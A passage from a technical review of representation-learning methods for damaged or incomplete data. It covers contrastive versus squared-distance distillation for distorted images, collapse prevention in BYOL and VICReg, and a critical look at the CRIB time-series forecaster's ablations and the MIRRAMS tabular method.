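| 50% of pixels missing | 41.3 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 82.2 |
| 75% missing | 24.0 | 75.7 | 84.0 | 80.4 |
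| 90% missing | 14.5 | 74.1 | 83.0 | 79.9 |
| Noise, s.d. 0.1 | 75.2 | 82.2 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Noise, s.d. 0.3 | 25.1 | 75.8 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
| Noise, s.d. 0.5 | 7.7 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 73.1 |
| Blur, width 21 | 51.2 | 76.4 | 83.2 | 80.9 |
| Blur, width 37 | 22.3 | 68.9 | 77.8 | 74.8 |

The student outperformed end-to-end fine-tuning under every distortion. With 10 per cent of the labels, it still did so in seven of the eight cases. With 5 per cent, it matched or beat the baseline under the heaviest masking and the strongest noise.

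This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of matching representations, because the two networks started from different weights. CLIP had learned from far more data than ImageNet contains, an advantage that Ravula and colleagues acknowledge. Fine-tuning CLIP on the labelled distorted images would have been a more informative baseline. But the original CLIP representations are nearly useless for heavily masked images, so most of the student's accuracy on those images must come from the additional training.

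The students also transferred fairly well to other data. On 100 different ImageNet classes, a student trained on masked images reached 80.1 per cent, against 67.5 for the baseline. Results on chest X-rays were mixed. The student scored higher than the baseline with missing pixels (84.0 against 82.1 per cent) but lower with noise (79.7 against 83.5).

Ravula and colleagues also tried filling in the missing pixels before classification. They used Deep Decoder, which fits a small untrained network to each damaged image, and passed the result to a classifier trained on clean images. Accuracy was 23.4 per cent with half the pixels missing and 20.4 per cent with 90 per cent missing. A linear classifier trained directly on half-masked images, using the frozen features of an ordinary ImageNet network, reached 46.3 per cent. This is weak evidence against imputation, because Deep Decoder learns nothing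 from other images and the clean-image classifier was not trained on its output.

The student handled new types of damage poorly. Ravula and colleagues trained one student on blur and Gaussian noise and tested it on 19 types of corruption. For six types, four of them kinds of noise, it was more accurate than a classifier fine-tuned only on clean images. On JPEG-compressed images, its accuracy was 61.1 per cent, compared with 77.8 per cent for that classifier.

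### How the contrastive loss works

The students learned from a variant of InfoNCE, a loss that *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced for predicting later parts of a signal from earlier ones. Given a damaged image and a batch of N clean ones, the student has to identify the clean image that the damaged one came from.

Let sᵢ be the student's representation of damaged image i and rⱼ the teacher's representation of clean image j, all scaled to length 1. The dot product sᵢ·rⱼ is then the cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. The correct match rᵢ is the positive, and the other N − 1 clean images are the negatives. The loss for image i is

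Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢ·rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢ·rⱼ/τ) ]

The fraction is the probability assigned to the correct answer, so this is the usual classification loss with one class per image in the batch. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Ravula and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 and batches of 256.

In a batch of three images, of a cat, a dog and a truck, the damaged cat might have a similarity of 0.8 to the clean cat, 0.6 to the dog and 0 to the truck. Dividing by τ = 0.1 gives 8, 6 and 0, and the exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 1. The probability of the correct match is 2,981/3,385, or 0.88, and the loss is 0.127.

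The probabilities of the wrong answers determine how strongly training pushes the student away from each negative. Here the dog has a probability of 0.119 and the truck 0.0003, so almost all the push is away from the dog. At τ = 1 the dog would have 0.36 and the truck 0.20. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the images easiest to confuse.

Suppose a second student has similarities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2·s·r, so both students are at a squared distance of 0.4 from the clean cat, and a plain distance penalty is the same for both. But the contrastive loss is 0.127 for the first student and 0.003 for the second, because the second student's error does not bring the cat closer to the dog.

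Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that log N minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two views, or how much information they share. Researchers have often used this to explain why contrastive learning works. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator of mutual information. Their corrected version estimated mutual information accurately but did not produce more useful representations. They conclude that the benefit of contrastive learning comes from learning density ratios, which express how much more often two views occur together than they would by chance.

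### Alignment and uniformity

Writing out the logarithm splits the loss into two terms:

Lᵢ = −sᵢ·rᵢ/τ + log Σⱼ exp(sᵢ·rⱼ/τ)

The first term equals ‖sᵢ − rᵢ‖²/(2τ) minus a constant, so it is a representation consistency penalty. The second term grows when the damaged image resembles many of the clean images in the batch. In the cat example, the first term is −8 and the second is 8.127.

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, call the corresponding properties alignment and uniformity. They studied the common case in which one network computes both representations. As the number of negatives grows, the loss minus the logarithm of that number approaches a sum of two terms. The first is smallest when both views of every image have the same representation. The second is smallest when the representations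 are spread evenly over the unit sphere, if the network can achieve that.

They then replaced InfoNCE with two simpler measures:

L_align = E‖f(x) − f(y)‖²

L_uniform = log E exp(−t·‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²)

Here x and y are views of the same image, x′ is an independently drawn image and t is a positive constant. On ImageNet-100, these two terms gave 74.6 per cent accuracy, against 72.8 per cent for the best contrastive loss. On the full ImageNet, the difference was negligible (67.7 against 67.5 per cent). The two terms did worse for sentences from books, with accuracy in classifying film reviews falling from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent.

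Both terms were necessary, since accuracy fell when Wang and Isola fine-tuned a trained network on only one of them. In experiments on STL-10, another image data set, the exact weights mattered little as long as their ratio stayed below about 4. With a much larger weight on alignment, all images ended up with the same representation.

For classification, uniformity has the disadvantage of also pushing apart images of the same class. In a random batch of 256 images from ImageNet-100, a damaged image of a cat has on average two or three negatives from its own class.

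### Collapse and shrinking representations

The STL-10 failure is collapse, which reduces the consistency penalty to zero. The network can also bring the penalty towards zero by shrinking its representation and enlarging the next layer's weights, but this rescaling does not destroy information.

The same loophole exists for other penalties on hidden activations. *Tripod* (2024) describes it for a penalty on second derivatives and replaces that penalty with a normalised one that does not depend on scale. Shrinking can also happen without a penalty. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022) reports that in auto-encoders with sigmoid units, the encoder weights shrank and the decoder weights grew. Sigmoid units are nearly linear for small inputs, which helped with reconstruction. Auto-encoders with shared encoder and decoder weights could not make this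 adjustment and reconstructed their inputs less well, so the shared weights that Rifai and colleagues used to prevent rescaling can also make reconstruction worse.

Ordinary weight decay on the output layer limits the shrinking. Suppose the penalty before rescaling is λP and weight decay adds μ‖W‖², where W contains the output weights. If the network multiplies its representation by c and divides W by c, the total becomes λc²P + μ‖W‖²/c². Its minimum over c is 2·√(λμP)·‖W‖, which depends on the distance between the views multiplied by the size of the output weights. Rescaling cannot change this product.

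Scaling every representation to length 1 prevents shrinking but not collapse, because the model can still map every input to the same point on the unit sphere. Measuring both the distance between views of one input and the average distance between different inputs helps distinguish shrinking from collapse. Rescaling leaves the ratio of these distances unchanged, while collapse reduces both to zero.

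### How different methods prevent collapse

With negatives, a collapsed network does no better than chance. All N candidate images have the same similarity, so the loss is log N, or about 5.5 for a batch of 256. Any information that helps identify the right image lowers the loss.

*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, a method that trains without negatives. An online network learns to predict a teacher's representation of another view of the same image. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the online network's weights, and the gradient stops at the teacher, so a training step cannot reduce the loss by moving the target. Only the online network has a predictor, which consists of a few extra layers. A linear classifier on BYOL's representations reached 74.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.3 for SimCLR, a leading contrastive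 method.

Both components were essential. In shorter training runs, BYOL reached 72.5 per cent accuracy, but only 0.2 per cent without the predictor and 0.3 per cent when the teacher was the current network with stopped gradients. Guessing would give 0.1 per cent. A frozen teacher with random weights prevented collapse, but the student reached only 18.8 per cent, which is still surprisingly good given that the random network's own representations gave 1.4 per cent.

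BYOL's loss would be zero if the network collapsed, so it's less obvious why it doesn't collapse. Grill and colleagues hypothesise that collapse is unstable as long as the predictor is close to optimal, because a constant feature doesn't help predict a target that still varies. In support of this, they removed the slowly moving teacher and still reached 66.5 per cent accuracy by making the predictor learn faster.

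Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, prevent collapse with explicit terms in the loss. For two batches of representations Z and Z′, the loss is

λ·s(Z, Z′) + μ·[v(Z) + v(Z′)] + ν·[c(Z) + c(Z′)]

where s is the mean squared distance between matching pairs. The variance term v penalises every dimension whose standard deviation over the batch is below 1. This rules out both a constant representation and a shrinking one. Bardes and colleagues use the standard deviation because the gradient of the variance itself vanishes as the representations come together, which is when the term is most needed.

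The covariance term c adds up the squared covariances between different dimensions. Without it, the network could satisfy the variance term by copying one feature into every dimension. In experiments, the network collapsed with neither term, reached 57.5 per cent on ImageNet with the variance term alone, and reached 68.6 per cent with both. The variance term also improved BYOL from 69.3 to 70.2 per cent, perhaps because BYOL collapses very slowly.

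A task loss also prevents collapse, since a constant representation cannot separate the classes. Grill and colleagues point to Mean Teacher, an earlier semi-supervised method that combines a label loss with a consistency penalty towards a slowly averaged teacher. BYOL without its predictor resembles Mean Teacher without labels, and it collapses. But a task loss protects only the distinctions that the labels require. *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning* (2023) adds the variance and covariance terms, but not the consistency penalty, to supervised training to encourage more diverse features.

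### What negatives add to a frozen teacher

A frozen, pretrained teacher seems to make negatives unnecessary. It gives different images different targets that training can't change, so a student that gives every image the same output can't reach zero distance. Ravula and colleagues say that squared distance is enough to prevent collapse in their set-up. Adding negatives to BYOL lowered its accuracy from 72.5 to 70.9 per cent, and retuning the temperature with the negatives in place only restored it.

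Ravula and colleagues trained students on images with 50 to 95 per cent of the pixels missing and tested them with 90 to 99 per cent missing. The student trained on squared distance alone did worst, although the reasoning above suggests it should do about as well as those trained with the contrastive loss. Three contrastive versions, which used the teacher's representations of other images, the student's, or both as negatives, did about equally well. A fourth version followed SimCLR and compared every representation with every other, including the teacher's with each other. It did clearly worse than these three, so extra comparisons do not always help.

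I would not put much weight on the size of the difference.

 

The comparison covers only one type of damage. The paper describes tuning the training settings for the contrastive student and the supervised baseline, but not for the squared-distance student.

Still, the result has a plausible explanation. With a frozen teacher, a collapsed student cannot get a perfect distance score, but it may still get a good one. Suppose any two clean images have teacher representations with a cosine similarity of 0.64. In a large data set, a student that ignores its input and always outputs the average of these representations, scaled to length 1, has a similarity of about 0.8 to every target. Its squared distance is about 0.4, the same as for the damaged cat above, but its contrastive loss is log N, no better than guessing. How useful negatives are with a frozen teacher therefore depends on how widely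 the teacher's representations are spread.

Heavier damage gives the student more reason to average. When 99 per cent of the pixels are gone, many originals are compatible with what remains, and the student minimises the squared distance by outputting the average of their representations, again scaled to length 1. Imputing the conditional mean reduces variation in the same way. According to *LM-SPT* (2025), which analyses the effect in speech networks, a student that minimises squared distance has representations that vary less than the teacher's. A loss based only on direction has the same problem and also produces representations of the wrong length. An average can still be useful for classification if most of the plausible originals belong to the same class, such as cats. Ravula and colleagues did not test whether averaging explains their result.

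The contrastive loss also has a drawback, because its minimum need not be at the teacher's representation. In a batch of two images whose clean representations r₁ and r₂ are 60 degrees apart, the loss for the first image is lowest when the student's representation points in the direction r₁ − r₂, which is 60 degrees from r₁ on the side away from r₂. With more images, the effects of different negatives partly cancel. Ravula and colleagues prove that the minimum matches the teacher exactly if the teacher's representations minimise the uniformity term.

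This matters if the classifier is already in use and can't be changed. When Ravula and colleagues combined the student with a linear classifier trained on clean images, accuracy was between 70.5 and 80.1 per cent, 4.7 to 7.6 points lower than with a classifier trained on distorted images. They report this test only for the contrastive student. Squared distance might do relatively better here, because it trains the student to reproduce the representations that the old classifier was trained on.

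The two losses can also be combined. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) continues CLIP's contrastive training on a small data set and adds a squared-distance penalty that keeps the image representations close to those of a frozen copy. According to the paper, contrastive training alone tends to overfit to the new image-text pairs and distort what CLIP had learned. The method also uses DINOv2 as a second teacher. Because DINOv2's representations have a different coordinate system, matching them directly would ruin the correspondence between images and text, so CLIP learns only which images DINOv2 represents as similar.

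### Newer comparisons on noisy images

Studies from 2025 give conflicting evidence on whether contrastive training makes networks more sensitive to damage. *A Large-Scale Analysis on Contextual Self-Supervised Video Representation Learning* (2025) added four kinds of noise to test videos and found that contrastive methods lost a larger share of their accuracy than non-contrastive ones. The most robust model, which lost 10.7 per cent of its accuracy, had learned to recognise rotations rather than to match two views, so the study provides little evidence for choosing between contrast and distance.

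In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), whether a method used negatives did not predict its robustness to one type of adversarial attack. Accuracy fell by about 54 per cent for MoCo v3, which is contrastive, and for BYOL, VICReg and Barlow Twins, which use no negatives. It fell by 64 per cent for DINO, which also uses none.

Labels seem to make a bigger difference. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) compared SimCLR with supervised training on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using the same augmentations for both. SimCLR's accuracy sometimes fell from about 80 to 40 per cent, while the supervised network declined much less. VICReg's representations also stopped separating the classes under strong noise. *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning* (2025) added heavy noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10 images. Methods based on the ordinary classification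 loss did best, followed by contrastive methods with labels, then contrastive methods without them. These results favour keeping the task loss during training when labels are available.

Ravula and colleagues' teacher needs clean images, but *Ditch the Denoiser* (2025) addresses the case where only noisy ones exist, such as radar images from satellites. It trains a denoiser on the noisy data, then uses a teacher's representations of the denoised images to guide a DINOv2-style student that receives the noisy ones. The extra loss from this guidance improved robustness under extreme noise, and the student doesn't need the denoiser after training. For missing data, an imputer could replace the denoiser, but its errors would become part of the student's target.

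### What the two views have in common

Matching rewards a network for keeping information that both views contain. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* with videos of a digit moving across a photograph. One view was a series of frames, and the other was a single later image that shared only selected properties with the video. They trained a network with a contrastive loss, then tested what a simple classifier or position predictor could recover from its representation.

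| Shared by the two views | Digit errors | Background errors | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 4.0 |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 |

Guessing at random among ten classes gives 90 per cent errors. When the views shared only the background, the network learned almost nothing about the digit. Surprisingly, the same happened when they shared all three properties. The background was probably enough to tell the videos apart, so the contrastive loss did little to make the network encode the digit.

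Tian and colleagues conclude that good views share the information needed for the task and as little else as possible. When they used two patches of one photograph as views, accuracy rose and then fell as the patches moved further apart. The best amount of masking is presumably also intermediate, and depends on the task.

BYOL appears less prone to such shortcuts. Two crops of a photograph usually have similar colours, which SimCLR can use to match them. With random crops as the only augmentation, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 67.9 to 40.3 per cent and BYOL's from 72.5 to 59.4. Grill and colleagues suggest that BYOL's training encourages it to keep every feature in the teacher's representation, even when colour alone would identify the image.

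The same shortcut could arise in medical records. If age and postcode are never missing, a model trained with a contrastive loss could match most imputed records to their originals using these two values and neglect the laboratory results. Squared distance to a frozen teacher would still penalise the student for losing anything the teacher encodes about those results that can be inferred from the imputed record. Neither loss can recover the rest, which is not shared between the views, like the remainder e in the two-feature example.

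## Forecasting time series with missing readings

When no complete copy of a time series is available, a consistency penalty can only compare one incomplete version with another. Yang, Hu and colleagues use such a penalty in CRIB, the consistency-regularised information bottleneck, which they first posted in September 2025. CRIB forecasts directly from an incomplete series, without a separate imputation network. Yang and colleagues argue that imputing before forecasting often does harm, and that the penalty is crucial for accuracy when many readings are missing. Their experiments partly support the first claim, but the paper's appendices cast serious doubt on the second.

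### From incomplete readings to a forecast

CRIB takes the last 24 time steps of every variable and predicts the next 24. For traffic sensors that report every five minutes, it uses two hours of readings to forecast the next two hours.

The model first cuts each variable's 24 readings into three patches of eight, and a small convolutional network turns each patch into a vector, called a token. With 325 traffic sensors, this produces 975 tokens. An attention mechanism then updates each token with a weighted average of information from all the others. If a sensor recorded almost nothing in one patch, its token can still receive information from the same sensor's other patches or from sensors on nearby roads. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so using patches instead of single readings reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of 64.

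For each token, the network then computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ in every dimension and draws the representation z from the normal distribution with those parameters. A two-layer predictor turns the representations into forecasts. Yang and colleagues kept the predictor simple so that good forecasts would have to come from good representations.

CRIB still does some imputation. Its software replaces missing readings with zeros and gives the network no missingness indicator, as Muyiiiii notes in *CRIB*, the method's official code page. Yang and colleagues normalise the series, so zero is probably each variable's average, and filling gaps with the average is a very crude form of imputation. One advantage is that few real readings are exactly zero, so the network can learn that a zero marks a gap, as Josse, Prost and colleagues showed for constants in general.

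### What the penalty adds to the bottleneck

The penalty is the mean squared distance between matching tokens of the observed series and of an altered copy, with a further 10 per cent of the observed time points hidden and Gaussian noise added:

L_consis = (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − zᵢ′‖²

Here n is the number of tokens, zᵢ is a token from the observed series and zᵢ′ is the same token from the altered copy.

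If 20 per cent of the readings are already missing, one view contains 80 per cent of all readings and the other 72. If 70 per cent are missing, the views contain 30 and 27 per cent, so the extra masking removes fewer readings as the data become sparser. The noise has a variance of 1, which is about as large as the natural variation in a normalised series. Yang and colleagues compare it to minor fluctuations in a sensor, but at this size it may well account for most of the distance between the two views. The penalty would then mainly make the network less sensitive to all its inputs, rather than prepare it for missing ones in particular.

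Both of CRIB's views are incomplete, so it never compares a complete series with an imputed one. In *Merlin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a teacher network receives the complete series, while a student network receives an incomplete version and learns to match the teacher's representations and forecasts. A contrastive loss also draws together versions of the same series with different missing rates. Unlike CRIB, *Merlin* requires complete training data.

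The rest of the training objective comes from the information bottleneck, a principle that favours representations containing little about the input except what helps with the task. In CRIB, the part about the task is just the squared forecasting error. The other part, called compactness, measures how far each token's distribution is from a standard normal distribution. For one dimension it equals

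½ · (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

The paper prints this with the opposite sign, presumably by mistake. The term is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, meaning the token is pure noise. Compactness therefore penalizes all information in the token, while the consistency penalty applies only to unstable information. A network could keep a detail of the traffic without increasing the consistency penalty if it could recover that detail equally well from both views.

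In practice, compactness hardly counts. Its default weight is one millionth, while the forecasting error and the consistency penalty each have a weight of 1. If the two views get independent random draws, the expected squared distance between their tokens is

‖μ − μ′‖² + Σ(σ² + σ′²)

so the consistency penalty also pushes the standard deviations towards zero. Balancing it against compactness alone gives a σ of about 0.0007, assuming that both terms are averages over tokens. The representation would then be almost deterministic.

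The weight on compactness is also too low to stop the network from reducing the distance between views by shrinking its representation. With the code's default of 32 dimensions, dividing μ and σ by 10 would add less than 0.0001 per token to the objective, compared with squared forecasting errors of 0.17 to 0.36 on one of the main data sets. The published equations include no token normalisation that would prevent this. Yang and colleagues report forecasting errors but no distances between views, so it is unclear whether their networks shrink their representations.

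### Raw series against imputed series

The main experiments use four data sets. PEMS-BAY contains traffic speeds from 325 sensors in California, and Metr-LA contains speeds from 207 sensors in Los Angeles County. Electricity contains 321 series of hourly power consumption, and ETTh1 contains seven measurements taken hourly from electrical equipment. Yang and colleagues deleted 20, 40, 60 or 70 per cent of the readings at random. They ran seven recent forecasting models on the incomplete series and again after TimesNet, a neural network, had filled in the missing readings.

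The table gives the mean absolute error for three of the data sets, averaged over the four missing rates.

| Forecaster | PEMS-BAY, raw | PEMS-BAY, imputed | Metr-LA, raw | Metr-LA, imputed | Electricity, raw | Electricity, imputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegRNN | 0.120 | 0.178 | 0.318 | 0.314 | 0.078 | 0.255 |
| WPMixer | 0.155 | 0.201 | 0.356 | 0.342 | 0.049 | 0.218 |
| iTransformer | 0.107 | 0.125 | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.034 | 0.130 |
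| PatchTST | 0.129 | 0.139 | 0.313 | 0.306 | 0.036 | 0.105 |
| DLinear | 0.156 | 0.148 | 0.399 | 0.366 | 0.074 | 0.210 |
| TimeXer | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.321 | 0.298 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| PAttn | 0.110 | 0.148 | 0.302 | 0.294 | 0.042 | 0.152 |

Imputation roughly tripled or quadrupled the errors on Electricity and raised PatchTST's error on ETTh1 from 0.324 to 0.386. On PEMS-BAY, it made every forecaster except DLinear less accurate, six of the seven in all. Yet in Yang and colleagues' opening example, which uses the same data with 40 per cent of readings missing, imputation reduces DLinear's accuracy.

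On Metr-LA, however, imputation lowered the mean absolute error of six forecasters but raised the mean squared error of also six. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so imputation probably improved the typical forecast but made the worst ones worse.

CRIB itself had lower average errors than any of these combinations, at 0.093 on PEMS-BAY, 0.262 on Metr-LA and 0.026 on Electricity.

The comparison puts imputation at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues trained TimesNet with 10 per cent of the readings missing, then used it with 20 to 70 per cent missing. A sensor had about 22 readings per 24-step window in training, but about seven at the highest missing rate. They chose this set-up to imitate cases where the true values are unknown. But an imputer can be trained at any missing rate without the true values, by hiding more of the available readings. CRIB creates its own second view in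 the same way.

The harm was often greatest at the lowest missing rate, so this mismatch doesn't seem to be its main cause. On PEMS-BAY, imputation raised TimeXer's error from 0.097 to 0.146 with 20 per cent of readings missing, but lowered it from 0.162 to 0.134 with 70 per cent missing. On Electricity, PatchTST's error after imputation fell as more readings went missing, from 0.143 at 20 per cent to 0.067 at 70. Removing more data should not make forecasting easier, so there may be some other problem with how the imputed series were produced. Until somebody explains this, the Electricity results are weak evidence against imputation in general.

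The "raw" series contain imputed values too, because an ordinary forecaster needs a number for every time step. If the missing readings become zeros for these models, as they do for CRIB, the experiment compares filling gaps with zeros to filling them with a neural imputer's estimates. A model can recognise the zeros as gaps, but it cannot tell TimesNet's estimates from real readings. When there are few gaps, recognising them may help more than having plausible values. When there are many, the input is mostly zeros and even a mediocre estimate could help. This would explain why imputation changed from harmful to helpful for TimeXer, but not why errors after imputation fell.

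### Other evidence on imputing before forecasting

A more accurate imputation can lead to a worse forecast. *Task-oriented Time Series Imputation Evaluation via Generalized Representers* (2024) gives an example with simulated data. In one version, two of every four readings are known, and the gaps are filled by straight-line interpolation with random noise added. In the other, two of every six are known, and the interpolation has no added noise. The noisy version had a higher mean squared error for imputation (0.104 against 0.058) but a lower one for forecasting (0.114 against 0.140). However, it also contained more real readings, which may be why its forecasts were better.

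In other experiments, better imputation improved forecasts. *Discretizing Continuous Time Series for Imputation with Masked Diffusion Training* (2026) uses a PatchTST forecaster trained only on complete series and keeps it fixed. On energy data, the paper's new imputer reduced the forecasting error by 16 to 19 per cent compared with CSDI, an older imputer. Accurate imputation should matter most for a fixed forecaster, because it cannot adjust to imputation errors. However, the experiment only compares imputers, so it does not show how the forecaster would perform with zeros in the gaps.

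*TSI-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of imputation methods for time series, found that some clearly improved forecasts on ETTh1, one of the data sets on which Yang and colleagues found that imputation did harm. In its regression tests, filling gaps with the mean or median gave larger errors than better imputers. The choice of imputer thus seems to matter a great deal, and Yang and colleagues tested only one in their two-stage experiments.

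Their later experiments on six more data sets also include ImputeFormer, an imputation model that apparently forecasts by treating future readings as more gaps to fill. With 70 per cent of readings missing on ETTh2, which is similar to ETTh1, ImputeFormer's error was 0.174, CRIB's was 0.172, and the best of the forecasters that ran directly on the incomplete series had 0.186. CRIB had the lowest mean absolute error on all six data sets at this rate, but on five of them its lead over the next-best method was 1 to 8 per cent. On Beijing air-quality data, CRIB's absolute error was slightly lower than SegRNN's (0.434 against 0.441), but its squared error was higher (0.801 against 0.760).

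In all these tests, the researchers created the gaps by deleting readings. The project also uses raw and imputed versions of AQI, an air-quality data set with 36 variables and natural gaps. According to Muyiiiii, it also uses hospital records from PhysioNet 2012. Natural gaps make the test more realistic because a monitor may fail for reasons connected with the weather or the pollution it measures. But forecasts can be scored only against recorded readings, so even these data provide little evidence of accuracy during the hours when monitors tend to fail.

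### Removing the penalty

In the main ablation on ETTh1, Yang and colleagues trained CRIB with and without the consistency penalty. Removing it raised the mean absolute error from 0.220 to 0.235 with 20 per cent of readings missing, and from 0.288 to 0.448 with 70 per cent missing. They conclude that the penalty is crucial for accuracy and stability.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of training on an altered copy of the input. CRIB computes the forecasting error only on the observed series, so the copy, which has extra gaps and noise, influences training only through the penalty. Removing the penalty therefore also removes the copy from training. A fairer comparison would include a third network trained to forecast from both versions, with no penalty on the distance between their representations. None of the published ablations does this. Even if the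 gain on ETTh1 is real, it might come from ordinary data augmentation rather than the penalty.

An appendix repeats the ablation on all four data sets:

| Data set | 20% missing, no penalty | 20% missing, full CRIB | 70% missing, no penalty | 70% missing, full CRIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.237 | 0.220 | 0.402 | 0.288 |
| Electricity | 0.0201 | 0.0150 | 0.0415 | 0.0380 |
| Metr-LA | 0.271 | 0.248 | 0.314 | 0.309 |
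| PEMS-BAY | 0.0959 | 0.0830 | 0.1296 | 0.1100 |

Full CRIB did better everywhere, but its advantage grew sharply with the missing rate only on ETTh1. On Electricity it shrank from 25 to 8 per cent, and on Metr-LA from 8 to 2 per cent. On PEMS-BAY it was 13 per cent at the lowest rate and 15 at the highest, but only 4 to 5 per cent in between. These results don't support the idea that the penalty is most useful when most readings are missing.

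The ETTh1 result has a further problem. For the same missing rate of 70 per cent, the error without the penalty is 0.448 in the main text and 0.402 in the appendix. Another set of experiments in the appendix varies the weight of the penalty, and its results at the default weight of 1 should match those of the full model. They match the model without the penalty instead:

| Missing on ETTh1 | No penalty (appendix) | Penalty at default weight | Full CRIB (as reported) |
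|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.220 |
| 40% | 0.274 | 0.274 | 0.251 |
| 60% | 0.338 | 0.337 | 0.267 |
| 70% | 0.402 | 0.403 | 0.288 |

The weight experiments also cover exchange rates, where the errors at the default weight match those reported for full CRIB at three of the four missing rates. These experiments therefore seem to use the complete method. The reported effect of compactness on ETTh1 is just as suspicious. Removing the compactness term supposedly raises the error with 70 per cent of readings missing from 0.288 to 0.400, although the term's weight is only one millionth. When Yang and colleagues instead reduced the weight to one ten-billionth, the error stayed at 0.403.

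The reported errors for full CRIB most likely come from an earlier round of experiments with different settings or code. Differences in rounding also support this explanation. On Electricity and PEMS-BAY, all of the full model's errors in the appendix have a zero in the fourth decimal place, apparently because they were rounded to three, while most of the reduced versions' errors do not. If this explanation is right, the other three data sets may have the same problem, and the ablations do not show how much the penalty contributes. On ETTh1, the runs that appear comparable suggest that it contributes almost nothing.

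Yang and colleagues report that CRIB's average error on ETTh1 is 0.256, more than 18 per cent below that of the strongest competitor, which puts the competitor at about 0.31. Using the errors from the weight experiments instead, CRIB's average would be 0.313, and its lead would disappear.

The very small error margins in the main ablation, such as 0.448 ± 0.002, are weak evidence that the results would hold if the network were trained again. The software reports the mean and variance across batches of test data. If the margins come from this output, they don't measure variation between training runs.

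Yang and colleagues also call the information bottleneck the foundation of their model, because removing it raised the error most on PEMS-BAY. But they removed compactness and the forecasting error together, so the network was never trained to forecast. When they removed only compactness, the error was 0.087 to 0.119, much closer to the full model's 0.083 to 0.110.

### How much weight the penalty can bear

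On PEMS-BAY, larger weights for the penalty and the bottleneck sometimes improved accuracy at low missing rates, but very large ones reduced it at high missing rates. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to over-regularisation, where the network is too constrained to learn the relationships between variables. The two-feature example from the first section suggests that the drop occurs because a heavy penalty makes the network respond less to readings that might go missing. When only three readings in ten are left, the network has to rely on them to forecast well.

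On ETTh1 with 70 per cent of readings missing, increasing the consistency penalty's weight from 0.1 to 5 raised the error only from 0.400 to 0.410, while a compactness weight of 10 raised it to 0.506. The exchange-rate results were more erratic. At 70 per cent missing, the error was 0.034 with a penalty weight of 0.1, 0.052 with the default weight of 1 and 0.036 with a weight of 5. The lightest penalty beat the default at three of the four missing rates, which is a reason to try weights well below the default, including zero, when using CRIB.

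## What the penalty adds to random masking in tables and cancer data

A network can learn to handle missing values without a consistency penalty if researchers train it to predict labels from randomly masked records. A penalty is worth its extra complexity only if it improves on this masked training. CRIB's ablation can't show whether its penalty does, because removing the penalty also removed the altered copies from training. Better evidence comes from ordinary tables, where single values are missing, and from medical data, where whole types of measurement are missing. In both, masked training with labels brings most of the gain, and the penalty adds little or nothing.

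### Two targets for one masked record

Suppose a network correctly predicts a 70 per cent risk of death from a patient's complete record, and researchers then hide some of the values at random. Masked training teaches the network to predict the label, which is 1 or 0, from the remaining values, while the penalty teaches it to match the 0.7 from the complete record. Among all patients whose masked records look the same, both targets have the same average, which is the true risk given the remaining values. With unlimited data and a network that can tell which values are missing, both targets therefore lead to the same prediction, and the penalty adds nothing to masked training.

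With limited data, the probability of 0.7 is a less noisy target than the label, which varies around it with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and using it requires no label. But the network's prediction from the complete record is often wrong, and the penalty passes that error on to the masked prediction. The penalty should therefore help most when labels are scarce but the network still predicts well from complete records, which is unusual.

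### From mutual information to three losses

Lee, Kang and Kim (2025) developed MIRRAMS for tables whose pattern of missing values changes between training and use. This can happen when a model moves to a hospital that orders different tests. Since the new pattern is unknown during training, they simulate it by hiding a further 20 per cent of the values in each training record at random.

Let a be a record as observed, with its natural gaps, and b the same record after the extra masking. f gives the predicted class probabilities, Y is the label and I is mutual information. Lee and colleagues want three conditions to hold:

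I(a; Y) ≈ I(f(a); Y)

I(b; Y) ≈ I(f(b); Y)

I(f(a); Y) ≈ I(f(a); f(b))

Under the first two conditions, the predictions keep all the information that the records contain about the label. The third is meant to keep irrelevant information out, much like Tian and colleagues' advice that two views should share what the task needs and little else. A fourth condition replaces f(a) with f(b) on the left of the third. It follows from the others if the extra masking removes almost no information about the label. This strong assumption fails in the two-feature example, where hiding x2 removes all information about e.

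These quantities are too hard to compute for real tables, so Lee and colleagues replace them with cross-entropies. The uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the prediction, H(Y | f(a)), has two parts. One is H(Y | a), the uncertainty that would remain even after seeing the whole record, which training cannot change. The other equals I(a; Y) − I(f(a); Y), the gap in the first condition. Minimising the ordinary classification loss on a therefore closes the gap. The same argument holds for b, so the first two losses are

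L₁ = −log f_y(a)

L₂ = −log f_y(b)

where f_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

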